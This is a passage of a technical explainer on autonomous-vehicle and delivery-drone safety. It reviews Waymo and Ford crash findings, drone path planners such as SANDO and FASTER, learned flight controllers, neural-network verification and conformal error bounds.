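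The fixes have not always worked. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a query into the school-bus remedy because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo has since fixed. Others had driven into closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November, without a collision.

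California had already banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide until it has a permanent fix. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so these failures are rare for the distance driven, but they still show how hard it is to specify when a stopped vehicle may move again.

### Ford BlueCruise and stationary cars

BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed on highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night, one in San Antonio at 74.7 mph and one in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. The drivers of all three stationary cars died. Neither the system nor the Ford drivers braked or steered away.

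The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes mainly to drivers who had stopped paying attention and relied too heavily on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. The NTSB found that Ford's collision-avoidance systems at the time probably could not handle a stationary car approached at highway speed in the dark. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 74.7 mph needs about 80 m to stop, excluding reaction time. In both crashes, a vehicle ahead had swerved out of the way moments earlier, which may have left the Ford's sensors little time with a clear view.

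Efforts to avoid false alarms are a common reason for poor performance with stationary objects. A parked car can look like a sign or a bridge to a forward radar, so designers may discount such echoes to prevent needless braking. The NTSB did not state in its published findings whether Ford did this.

Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to prevent. The limit in that work zone was 45 mph, and the same braking would stop a car from that speed in 29 m instead of 75 m. Ford let drivers set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above the limit and switch off automatic emergency braking. Its driver-monitoring system restarted its distraction timer after a brief glance at the road, and could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that Ford change all of these features in new vehicles.

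### From the road to the air

The lesson from Tempe also applies to drones. A drone's software may label a child crawling in a garden as a person, then an animal, then an unknown object, but it should keep one record of the child's movements throughout. An MK30 cruises faster than Uber's car was travelling, so it covers more distance during any delay.

However, a drone that stops needlessly does less harm than a car that does so, because it carries no passengers and no one is driving close behind it. It can therefore act on weaker evidence, although each stop delays a winged aircraft and uses battery power.

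The lesson from San Francisco is harder to apply to drones. The MK30 that hit a cart at Pendleton in February 2025 came to rest on the ground and then climbed again, much as the Cruise taxi moved off after its first stop. Staying put was the right default for the taxi, because a car can hold its brakes for hours without knowing where it is or what it has hit. A drone in the air has no such default, because it cannot hover indefinitely or safely stop its motors. Every fallback manoeuvre for a drone therefore depends on a correct diagnosis, which may have to come from sensors damaged in the collision.

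Human backup is the part of self-driving car safety that transfers worst to drones. The drivers in the Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes could see the road and brake, but still did not react in time. Amazon's flight monitors have no live video, so a drone's software would gain nothing by waiting for one of them to notice an obstacle.

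## SANDO: a real-time planner and what happens when it finds no safe path

Sometimes a delivery drone's planner can't find a safe path around an obstacle because none exists. Amazon has published little about what the MK30's planner does in that case. Far more is public about SANDO, a planner for small drones that MIT researchers released in April 2026, including how often it found no path in flight.

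### From laser points to a path

SANDO's test drone has four propellers and a lidar that scans all around it. The software maps the surrounding space as small cubes. A cube that stays occupied for long enough counts as static. A cube that changes from free to occupied counts as part of a moving object, unless it has many static neighbours. Such a cube is probably the edge of a wall that the lidar measured slightly differently between scans. SANDO groups the moving cubes, fits a box around each group and matches it to the nearest object from the previous scan. This matching can mistake one person for another when their paths cross.

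A filter then estimates each object's position, velocity and acceleration. The forecast ignores the acceleration and assumes constant velocity, because the position error caused by a wrong acceleration grows with the square of time. After two seconds, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² puts the forecast 2 m out, while a velocity error of 0.3 m/s puts it 0.6 m out. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, SANDO does not need to label an object to forecast its path.

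SANDO then searches the cubes for a short, coarse route to the goal, penalizing cubes near obstacles or along their forecast paths. It forbids only the cubes that obstacles occupy now. If it forbade everywhere a moving obstacle might go, the drone could be inside a forbidden area at the next search, which would then have no permitted starting point.

SANDO builds a corridor of free space around this route from overlapping convex shapes (shapes with no dents). It divides the next few seconds into layers, usually five, and builds separate shapes for each layer because the free space changes as obstacles move. The route search treats unobserved space as free, but the corridors treat it as occupied. If the route leads into unobserved space, SANDO moves the goal back to a point that nothing emerging from that space could reach during the plan.

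The last step turns the corridor into a path the drone can fly. The path has one cubic curve per layer, each defined by four control points. Each curve stays within the region spanned by its control points, so if all four lie inside one convex shape, the whole curve does too. With five curves and two shapes per layer, there are 32 ways to assign curves to shapes. The optimiser searches for the assignment and curves that give the smoothest flight within the drone's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

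Five cubic curves have 20 unknowns along each axis, but the start, the end and the joins between curves fix 18 of them. Solving for those 18 in advance cut the average optimisation time in one benchmark from 12.8 to 6.8 ms. SANDO also runs several optimisations in parallel with different flight durations and uses the first that succeeds.

### Penalties and hard limits

SANDO's corridors are hard constraints, so the optimiser returns either a path inside them or no path at all. Many fast planners use soft constraints instead. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *EGO-Planner*, describe a planner that minimises a weighted sum of penalties:

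J = λₛJₛ + λ꜀J꜀ + λ_dJ_d

Jₛ penalises abrupt motion, J꜀ penalises closeness to obstacles, and J_d penalises breaches of the drone's speed and acceleration limits. The weights λ set how much each term matters.

The collision penalty starts when the path comes within a chosen clearance of an obstacle, and grows with the cube of the shortfall. With a clearance of 0.5 m, a control point 0.4 m from a wall adds 0.001, one touching the wall adds 0.125, and one 10 cm inside the wall adds 0.215. Because the penalty is finite, a path that clips the wall can have the lowest total penalty if it is smooth enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore check a tube around the finished path for collisions. Their optimiser succeeded in 89% of trials on random maps.

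The main advantage of soft constraints is speed. Earlier planners of this type first calculated the distance from every nearby cube to the nearest obstacle, which could take about 70% of the planning time. EGO-Planner looks up obstacles only where the path runs into them. It needed about 0.8 ms per plan, compared with 7.3 ms for an earlier planner. It is designed for static surroundings but can handle obstacles slower than 0.5 m/s, about a third of walking pace.

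A hard constraint prevents only the violations that engineers write it to cover. FASTER, another MIT planner, originally applied its speed limit at only the first control point of each curve. When SANDO's developers tested it with five curves, 38% of the points along its paths exceeded the limit. Applying the limit at every control point removed the violations.

### When free space does not stay free

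*FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner for flying quickly through partly observed places without the risk of treating unobserved space as free. It computes a fast path that continues into unobserved space, and a back-up path that branches off it and stops within space known to be free. The drone flies the start of the fast path and takes the back-up only if it fails to get a new plan in time. It reached 7.8 m/s in real flights.

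FASTER keeps its old plan if either optimisation is infeasible, if the first stretch of the new path enters unobserved space, or if the computation takes too long. Tordesillas and colleagues prove that a drone following these rules never leaves free space, because each new plan is built to stay in free space and the old plan remains free if there is no new one. The old plan is guaranteed to remain free only because the theorem assumes that the map has no errors and that nothing moves. A person walking at 1.5 m/s could get 3 m into a braking path that takes two seconds to fly.

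SUPER, from the University of Hong Kong, also computes two paths. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) reports that it cut failure rates by a factor of 35.9 compared with other methods and flew at over 20 m/s in real tests while avoiding thin obstacles. According to the university's press office, SUPER's lidar detects obstacles up to 70 m away. With the braking and reaction time assumed earlier, a drone could stop within that distance from 20 m/s but not from the MK30's cruising speed.

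Researchers disagree about whether SUPER's constraints are hard. *MMH-Planner* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls them hard because SUPER builds corridors, while *SANDO* calls them soft because the solver enforces them through penalties. In *SANDO*'s simulated forests, 8% to 13% of the points on SUPER's paths broke the jerk limit, but SUPER reached the goal without a collision in every run. However, the trees in those forests did not move, and SUPER's back-up path, like FASTER's, is safe only if the space it crosses stays free.

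### How far each obstacle grows

SANDO replaces the assumption that free space stays free with an assumed top speed for every moving obstacle. It draws a box around each obstacle and extends every side by the distance the obstacle could travel, plus margins:

growth in layer n = v n Δt + e + r

Here *v* is the obstacle's assumed top speed and Δt is the duration of a layer. The margin *e* covers errors in the obstacle's measured position and the drone's deviations from its path, and *r* is half the drone's width. On the test drone, *e* was 0.3 m and *r* was 0.45 m.

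At 2 m/s with half-second layers, an obstacle grows by 1 m on each side in the first layer and 4 m in the fourth, before the margins are added. The table shows how this narrows the gap between two obstacles whose facing sides are 8 m apart. The last two columns include the margins and give the width left for the drone's centre.

| Layer | Ends after | Growth at 2 m/s, without margins | Gap left at 2 m/s | Gap left at 0.6 m/s |
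|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 1 m | 4.5 m | 5.9 m |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 2 m | 2.5 m | 5.3 m |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 3 m | 0.5 m | 4.7 m |
| 4 | 2.0 s | 4 m | None | 4.1 m |
| 5 | 2.5 s | 5 m | None | 3.5 m |

At 2 m/s, the gap closes in the fourth layer even if both obstacles are still or moving apart, because the rule uses only their top speed. The drone can still pass between them if it gets through within 1.5 seconds. If it can't, and every other route also closes, the planning problem is infeasible.

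Growing obstacles layer by layer leaves much more space open than a simpler rule that applies the last layer's growth to every layer. In a simulated forest with 200 obstacles, SANDO reached the goal in all ten runs with the layer-by-layer rule and in three of ten with the simpler one.

Engineers can also set a different top speed for each axis, which would help over a garden. A child who can run at 4 m/s could reach anywhere within 8 m by the end of the fourth layer, so the box would cover most of a small lawn. But a child moves very little vertically, so the box would hardly grow upwards, and a drone hovering at 13 ft would stay clear of it.

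The rule is far too cautious for avoiding other aircraft. An MK30 braking at 5 m/s² takes six seconds to stop from cruising speed, and in that time the space the rule treats as occupied by a light aircraft flying at 50 m/s expands by 300 m in every direction. A detect-and-avoid planner has to rely more on forecasts of where the aircraft is going.

### How SANDO performed

SANDO's developers compared it with other planners in a simulated forest 100 m long and 40 m wide, where about 65% of the obstacles moved. Each figure in the table is the share of ten runs in which the drone reached the goal without a collision.

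| Planner and what it knew | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDO, exact current positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EGO-Swarm2 (a successor to EGO-Planner), exact positions and forecasts | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| FAPP, exact positions and velocities | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| I-MPC, exact positions, velocities and sizes, at its best setting | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| SANDO, using only a simulated depth camera | 80% | 60% | 40% |

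The last row is the most relevant to a real drone, which doesn't get exact positions. The planner was the same as in the first row, so the difference comes from sensing. Most of the collisions happened because SANDO detected a moving obstacle too late. The simulated camera's narrow field of view made the test harder than flying with the real drone's lidar. The 200 obstacles were also packed much more densely than in the air above a street, at one for every 20 m².

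More elaborate plans did not help in the densest forest. With the planning distance held at 3 m, raising the number of shapes per layer from two to three cut the success rate from 40% to 10% and increased the optimisation time from 5.5 to 8.8 ms. Planning 5 m ahead instead of 2 m had the same effect on success, because a longer plan gives obstacles more time to grow. The difference between four successes in ten and one in ten could easily be chance, but both effects are consistent with how the planner works.

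The developers then flew a real drone 18 times without a collision. In six flights the obstacles were static and the speed limit rose from 1 to 6 m/s. The other twelve flights had up to five moving obstacles. These were foam shapes on wheeled platforms that moved at about 0.5 m/s, except in one flight where the obstacle was a person walking at random. From 18 flights, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision rate in such conditions is below about 15% per flight.

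Replanning took 18 to 36 ms on average, depending on the flight. Even at an MK30's cruising speed, a drone travels only about a metre in 36 ms.

### An obstacle tracked 1.2 seconds before closest approach

The most difficult flight was the first with five moving obstacles, in an 8 m by 20 m area with a speed limit of 2 m/s. SANDO began tracking one obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the drone's closest approach to it. By calculation, a drone flying straight at 2 m/s with the same acceleration and jerk limits needs about a second to stop, so there was almost no time to spare.

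Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of replanning attempts failed, compared with 6.6% in the rest of the flight. The overall failure rate was 21.5%, so those 2.5 seconds accounted for about a fifth of the attempts and three-quarters of the failures.

Late tracking can make planning infeasible even with unlimited computing power. SANDO makes no allowance for an obstacle's motion until it identifies the obstacle as moving, so the drone may fly close to it. Once tracking starts, the box around the obstacle grows. The obstacles in these flights were about 0.3 m wide, and with the margins each box reached at least 0.9 m from the obstacle's centre. A drone already inside the box has no permitted starting point, so it cannot get a valid plan until it or the obstacle moves away.

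SANDO estimated that the drone's centre came within 0.34 m of the obstacle's centre. At that distance the drone and obstacle would have touched, but they did not, so the estimate must have been wrong. The error was probably similar to the average errors of 0.29 to 0.43 m that motion-capture cameras measured in earlier flights.

When SANDO finds no new path, the drone keeps flying the old one, which always ends with the drone at a standstill. If SANDO still has no new path when the drone reaches that point, the drone hovers and SANDO tries again. The longest stretch without a new plan was 677 ms in this flight and 700 ms in the next. The drone never reached the end of an old path in the flights with several moving obstacles. A drone flying at 2 m/s covers 1.4 m in 700 ms.

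Retrying quickly doesn't help much against this kind of failure. If the attempts ran back to back at the flight's average of 22 ms, about 30 failed during the 677 ms stretch. If each attempt had independently had a 78% chance of failing, the chance of 30 consecutive failures would be about 1 in 1,700. The failures probably had a common cause that lasted until the drone and the obstacle had moved apart.

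The fallback also did not guarantee safety when SANDO began tracking this obstacle. An old path is guaranteed safe only from the obstacles SANDO was tracking when it planned that path. SANDO had planned the path the drone was flying at that point without allowing for this obstacle's movement.

### What the safety theorem assumes

SANDO's developers prove that its paths are free of collisions for the length of each plan, on five assumptions:

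- No moving obstacle exceeds its assumed top speed.
- The measured position of each obstacle is within the margin *e* of its true position along every axis.
- The box around each obstacle is at least as large as the obstacle.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that SANDO isn't tracking is in unobserved space.

The proof relies on the corridor never overlapping the obstacles' enlarged boxes. The path stays inside the corridor because its control points do, and each obstacle stays inside its box because it can't move faster than the box grows. The drone and the obstacles therefore can't collide.

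The developers acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly hold for their real drone. They set *e* to 0.3 m, but the average error in an obstacle's position was about 0.3 m in three of the four flights where they could measure it, and 0.43 m for the walking person. The drone also strayed from its planned path by 0.21 to 0.57 m (root-mean-square), partly because its onboard computer made it heavy.

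The difficult flight violated the last assumption, since the obstacle was neither tracked as moving nor hidden. The box size can also be wrong, because a lidar often detects only one face of an object. From the front, it can measure a van's 2 m width but not its 6 m length, so SANDO could plan a path through the back of the van.

A larger margin would bring the drone closer to the theorem's conditions but make more plans infeasible. Covering the largest measured position and tracking errors together would take a margin of about 1 m. The box around a 0.3 m obstacle would then be 3.2 m wide before any growth. Two such obstacles side by side in a room 8 m wide would leave the drone's centre only 0.7 m. The smaller margin worked in these flights partly because the obstacles moved more slowly than the assumed 0.6 m/s and rarely headed straight for the drone.

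### Why a safe plan now does not guarantee the next

A planner is recursively feasible if having a valid plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. SANDO lacks this property, whereas FASTER has it in a static world because the old plan always remains valid.

Suppose SANDO has a plan that is safe for 2.5 seconds. A tenth of a second later, it needs a new plan that is safe for another 2.5 seconds. The old plan covers only the first 2.4 seconds of that period, and no one has shown that the drone can stay safe for the last 0.1 seconds. Usually it can, because new measurements replace the old worst case and most obstacles have moved less than they could have. But an obstacle may reach the drone's stopping point just after the old plan ends, which would make hovering there unsafe.

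Some planners solve this by fixing the end time of the whole flight, so that each new plan covers less time than the last and the old plan always remains valid. This works for short tasks, but in a four-minute delivery flight, an obstacle with a top speed of 2 m/s could move up to 480 m. The planner would have to treat that whole area as occupied, which would block every corridor around the customer's house before take-off.

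A drone could also guarantee its safety by always being able to flee, but that requires it to be faster than every obstacle and to have open space around it. A delivery drone might be able to do this at 200 ft, though it could not outrun a helicopter. Between a house and a tree, it can only flee upwards, where it might hit a cable.

### Late, oscillating and skipped replanning

A safe plan can be useless if it arrives late, because the drone has already passed the point where the plan begins. FASTER therefore starts each new path where the drone will be after a short delay, typically 1.25 times the previous computing time. If the last plan took 30 ms to compute, the next path starts 29 cm ahead of a drone flying at 7.8 m/s. If the computation overruns, FASTER discards the result.

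*LOONG* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the delay by planning and controlling the drone in one optimisation, which runs 100 times a second. A small neural network, trained on examples from a slower optimiser, chooses how long the drone should spend on each part of the path. The drone reached 18 m/s. At that speed, it travels 18 cm between plans.

Late replanning can also force a drone to stop. *TRUST-Planner* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing planners often can't find an alternative quickly enough when an obstacle suddenly changes course, which causes frequent abrupt stops. Its planner keeps several paths ready that pass the obstacles on different sides, and updates them in parallel. This would suit a winged delivery drone, which needs less distance to swerve than to stop. The alternatives help only if the same obstacle doesn't block them all.

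A planner that replans often can also oscillate between routes. Suppose a mast stands directly ahead and the routes to its left and right are almost equally long. A small change in the map can make the left route shorter in one plan and the right route shorter in the next. A drone that always takes the shorter route may keep switching until it is too close to the mast to pass on either side.

FASTER reduces this risk by comparing the new route with the old one whenever their directions differ by more than about 15°. It adjusts the old route to avoid any newly detected obstacles, estimates how long each route would take given the drone's current motion, and chooses the quicker one. A drone already moving left would lose time by turning right, so it tends to keep going left. Li and colleagues address a related zigzag, which occurs when a planner aims each short path at a fixed intermediate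 point. They instead let the path end anywhere on a surface at a set distance from the destination.

Replanning less often saves computing power and avoids needless changes of direction. In Zhao and colleagues' version, "lazy replanning", the drone keeps its path until its speed or safety deteriorates. When the way towards the goal looks clear, their planner computes a path without collision constraints. This works if the map is complete, but the way could also look clear because a cable is missing from the map. The drone would then have to detect the cable later, and that detection would have to trigger a new plan in time.

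If a new obstacle threatens the path, the same planner switches to an emergency mode. This mode uses soft constraints because hard ones may yield no path in complex surroundings. Zhao and colleagues accept that the drone may then exceed its normal speed or acceleration limits. Guan and colleagues warn against soft constraints in the same situation, because a penalty may not keep a fast drone away from an obstacle that appears suddenly.

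Both arguments have merit, because breaking some constraints is much worse than breaking others. SANDO's boxes include the obstacle, a margin for error, and room for movements the obstacle may never make. When the drone is inside a box but hasn't hit anything, a hard constraint leaves it with no path, while a penalty could still guide it out. A planner could give up the room for movement first and the margin for error next, but never the space the obstacle occupies. The resulting path would not be guaranteed safe, so the drone would still need a separate safety monitor, but the path would take account of the new obstacle, which the old one might not.

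## Neural networks that steer a drone directly from its sensors

SANDO builds a map and a corridor of free space before it computes a path. Some researchers skip these steps and train a neural network to turn depth images or a few range readings directly into flight commands. A depth image records the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces good outputs on practice examples.

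The trained network runs the same calculation on every image, so it takes almost the same time whether the scene is empty or crowded. It also produces a command even when no safe path exists, so the drone can't use a failed path search as a signal to stop.

### Learning from a planner with perfect information

Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, trained a network entirely in simulation, then flew it through real forests, snowy mountain terrain and a collapsed building. The network learned by imitating a slow planning program that was given the exact positions of the drone and every simulated obstacle, with no time limit. The program sampled many possible paths for the next second and kept good ones that avoided the obstacles.

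The network had to predict those paths from a depth image, the drone's velocity and attitude, and the direction it was meant to fly, all of which a real drone would have. It produced three paths, each with an estimated collision cost, and a conventional controller followed the one with the lowest. Predicting only one path could have been dangerous, because the planner might pass a tree on either side, and a network that learned the average of the two would steer into the tree.

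Networks trained in simulation often fail on real drones because simulated images differ from real ones. Depth images differ less than photographs do. Loquercio and colleagues also computed their simulated depth by stereo matching, much as the real camera does, so the training images had gaps and errors similar to those in real depth images.

The drone never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s. In natural surroundings at 7 m/s it completed 8 of 10 flights, and in both failures it was turning so fast that the obstacle entered the camera's view very late. At 10 m/s it succeeded 60% of the time, and most of its failures happened near gaps less than a metre wide. The planning program often found no path at 10 m/s, so the network had few paths to imitate.

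### Training through the physics of flight

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, did without the planning program. Their simulator treats the drone as a single point and moves it in steps of Δt = 1/15 of a second:

p′ = p + v Δt + ½ a Δt²

Here *p* is the position, *v* the velocity and *a* the acceleration. A computer can differentiate this formula to calculate how much each earlier command contributed to a near miss, then adjust the network's weights accordingly. For example, an extra 1 m/s² to the left during one step adds 0.067 m/s of sideways speed, which moves the drone 10 cm over the next 1.5 seconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, has to estimate these effects from many simulated flights. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it needed ten times as much simulated experience.

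Each round of training used 64 simulated ten-second flights among randomly placed planes, boxes, spheres and cylinders. The computer then reduced a total penalty:

L = L_v + 2L_c + 0.01L_a + 0.001L_j

L_v penalises departures from the target velocity, averaged over two seconds so that a brief detour adds little to the penalty. L_a and L_j penalise acceleration and jerk. L_c, the collision term, multiplies the drone's speed towards the nearest obstacle by a penalty that grows as the clearance shrinks. With half a metre of clearance, the main part of this term is 1.25 at 5 m/s and 0.5 at 2 m/s, so the network learns to slow down as well as to steer. All four terms are soft constraints.

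Training with exact derivatives pushed the network to react to obstacles beyond its camera's range, because an early command shifts the drone further than a late one. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the influence of later events by e^(−0.92t), where t is the number of seconds since the command. A near miss counts at 40% of its full weight one second after a command and 16% after two seconds.

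One neural network system flew a 365 g drone through a real forest at up to 20 m/s, using a $21 computer. In complex environments it succeeded 90% of the time, against 60% for the previous best system. It avoided swinging obstacles and flew through a closing gate, although it had trained only with static obstacles.

One version used no position or velocity estimate, so errors in those estimates could not affect it. It reached its target in all ten flights at each of 4, 7 and 10 m/s, while a version that used a camera-based velocity estimate failed more often, especially at the higher speeds.

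The research appeared in a journal as *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025). According to its supplement, the network takes 3.74 ms to run on the drone's own computer. The camera takes an image every 67 ms, and the flight controller needs about another 67 ms to start responding. The network therefore accounts for less than 3% of the worst-case delay of about 137 ms, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 2.7 m.

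The 20 m/s result would not carry over to a delivery drone. The small drone's motors can lift 3.6 times its weight, so it could brake at up to about 34 m/s² and stop from 20 m/s in 6 m, ignoring the time it needs to tilt. An MK30 braking at the assumed 5 m/s² would need 40 m.

Cables would also be a problem because the drone shrinks its depth images to 16 by 12 pixels before the network uses them. It first keeps one reading from each block of pixels to make a 32 by 24 image, then keeps the nearest of every four readings. If the original is 480 by 360 pixels, the first step keeps only one of every 225 readings, and a level cable one pixel thick has about a 1 in 15 chance of lying on a row that is kept. Finer images are not an easy fix, since a network trained on 128 by 96 images did better in training but worse in testing, perhaps because it had learned details that noisy depth images don't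 reproduce.

### How the networks fail

In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own network with four other systems in simulated forests. Their network directly commands the drone's rotation rates and total thrust, so no separate controller has to follow a path that the drone may be unable to fly. They trained it through a simulation that includes rotation and motor lag. The table gives each system's successful runs out of 25 in a forest with one obstacle per 12.5 m².

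| System | Told to fly at 3 m/s | 6 m/s | 9 m/s | 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Planner (map and path search) | 25 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Loquercio and colleagues' network | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| YOPOv2 (network that predicts paths) | 22 | 23 | 21 | 12 |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues' network | 25 | 25 | 23 | 19 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues' network | 25 | 25 | 25 | 23 |

The two best systems succeeded partly by flying slower than the commanded speed. At a commanded 12 m/s, Li, Wang and colleagues' network averaged 7.6 m/s and Zhang, Hu and colleagues' averaged 5.6 m/s. The comparison also somewhat favours the team that trained its network in the simulator that produced the test images.

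The 2021 network's result is the most worrying. It failed 20 of 25 runs at 3 m/s, though it had never crashed at that speed in real forests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues similarly found that it did well in the simulated forest where it had trained but very badly in a city. In the new forest it often switched between passing left and passing right, but it kept producing paths at the usual rate, and the drone got no signal that the scene was unfamiliar.

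Zhang, Hu and colleagues' network failed differently, sometimes braking so sharply that the drone pitched up and swung its camera away from the obstacles. When Li, Wang and colleagues flew it in a real forest with about one tree per square metre, the drone bobbed up and down so much that its camera periodically pointed at the ground, and it crashed. Li, Wang and colleagues' own network slowed to about 3 m/s in the densest part of that forest and reached 7.5 m/s in a sparser one. They mainly report the speed and path of these outdoor flights and give no success rate.

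When a drone flies straight at a wide obstacle such as a wall, moving sideways doesn't change its distance from the obstacle, so training on the derivative leads the network only to brake. Li, Wang and colleagues made their network swerve instead by shifting the nearest obstacle point to one side during training. Swerving suits a fast drone among trees, but a delivery drone drifting towards a house at 2 m/s would do better to stop. Their network also can't navigate a maze, so they recommend pairing it with a planner that chooses the direction.

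### A collision in the sensors' blind spot

*Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) tests a much simpler system on a palm-sized drone. Three sensors measure the distance ahead, to the left and to the right. The software marks these readings on a small grid, where they fade over time, then shrinks the grid to 8 by 8 cells and passes it to the network. The network has about 17,000 weights and controls only how fast the drone turns, while the forward speed stays constant.

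In the most crowded large simulation, the network reached its target 79% of the time, against 71% for a conventional optimiser with the same sensors. The drone then made 12 real flights in an area of 1.63 by 2 m. In three of them it had to pass four fixed cylinders, each 10 cm across, and it hit a cylinder in one of these flights. The results section describes this collision, but the abstract mentions none in the real flights.

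The front sensor sits between two propellers, and its narrow beam does not cover the full width of the drone. If the beam is treated as a line and the propellers reach 6 cm to either side of it, the drone will hit a cylinder of 5 cm radius whose centre is between 5 and 11 cm off that line, even though the cylinder never touches the beam. The side sensors would detect it only once it was alongside, after a front propeller had struck it.

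In the next flight, the researchers moved the target slightly. The drone turned more sharply after the first cylinder, its right-hand sensor partly detected the cylinder it had hit before, and the drone got past. No beam had touched that cylinder in the earlier flight, so more training on the same readings could not have revealed it.

Weaving can help because it sweeps the beams across a wider area. In simulation, an S-shaped path raised the success rate from 79% to 83%. The drone that crashed was using the version without weaving. Weaving used about 1% more energy in simulation, but in real flight it made the battery voltage fall 1.8 times as far.

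### What networks gain and what they give up

The main argument for these networks is their short delay. On the same desktop processor, Loquercio and colleagues' network took 10.3 ms per image, while a map-based planner took 65.2 ms. The planner spent three-quarters of its time updating the map and only 1.4 ms planning. It could also need two or three observations of an obstacle before adding it to the map. The networks' advantage has since narrowed, because the planner SANDO replans in 18 to 36 ms on a real drone.

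Networks can also learn to tolerate noisy input. Loquercio and colleagues flew simulated drones towards a pole 6 m away. When they replaced perfect depth images with realistic, noisy ones, a map-based planner failed every run at 5 m/s and above. The network's success rate did not fall at speeds up to 7 m/s, and fell by only 10% at 10 m/s. However, a network can't recover what the camera never recorded. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) lists motion blur, limited brightness range and delay as continuing problems for cameras in fast flight.

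The strongest objection is that good test results don't guarantee safe flight in a new scene. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues warn that wind and worn hardware can also take a fixed network outside the conditions it trained for. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) respond by adding a filter that changes the network's command as little as possible to keep the drone clear of the nearest detected obstacle. The filter takes about 0.09 ms to run, but it relies on the same depth images as the network.

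Faults are also hard to trace. After the Tempe crash, investigators traced the wrong forecasts to specific rules in Uber's software, which Uber then changed. A network that goes straight from image to command has no such rules to inspect. Engineers can replay the images and find which pixels changed the output, but the cause is spread over thousands of weights. They would usually fix the fault by retraining the network, which can change the drone's behaviour in scenes it used to handle well.

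### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof can establish some facts about a network for every input in a given range, which no number of test flights can do. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a detect-and-avoid system for drones that advises whether to turn and how sharply. Researchers compressed its very large table of advice into 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and contains 300 ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

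Once it is known which ReLUs have positive inputs, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases, positive or not, only when the proof required it. A unit whose input is always between 4 and 6, for example, never needs splitting. The paper proved that many of the networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It also found inputs that violated some other properties, and some checks ran out of time.

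Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN settle most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds. They can also handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but typically prove only that tiny changes to one image don't change its label.

Obstacle avoidance from images is harder to verify. Even the tiny depth image used by Zhang, Hu and colleagues has 192 numbers, while ACAS Xu has five inputs. By calculation, their network has more than 20,000 units, and a proof would need to consider two cases for each. The network also carries a memory from one image to the next, so a proof has to cover sequences of images.

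Stating what to prove is even harder. "An aircraft straight ahead and approaching" can be defined by a range for each of five numbers, but no formula describes every image that contains a cable. Depth images make this somewhat easier, because engineers can calculate the image that a cylinder at a given position would produce and check every position. Such a proof would cover only ideal cylinders and the sensor errors the engineers had included.

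Proving that each command is sensible also doesn't prove that the flight is safe. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the ACAS Xu networks over whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight. They still found encounters that ended in collisions.

### Putting a bound on sensor error

Conformal prediction gives a weaker but more widely applicable guarantee, a statistical bound on an error. It needs no model of the sensor or network, only calibration measurements for which the truth is known. Suppose engineers make 19 test flights past surveyed obstacles and record the most by which the drone overestimated a distance on each flight. The made-up results, in metres and in order of size, are:

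0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.75, 1.40

To get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − α, the engineers take the *k*th smallest of their *n* errors, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 90%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest calibration error, 0.75 m. If the drone measures a wall at 6 m, its planner should treat the wall as 5.25 m away. If the next flight is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It exceeds the bound only if it is one of the two largest, which has a 10% chance.

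For 95%, the bound rises to 1.40 m. For 99%, *k* is 20, but 19 flights give only 19 errors, so the engineers would need at least 99 flights. A bound that fails at most once in a million flights would need 999,999. At 6,000 flights a day, a 90% bound could fail on 600 of them, though most of those failures would not cause a collision.

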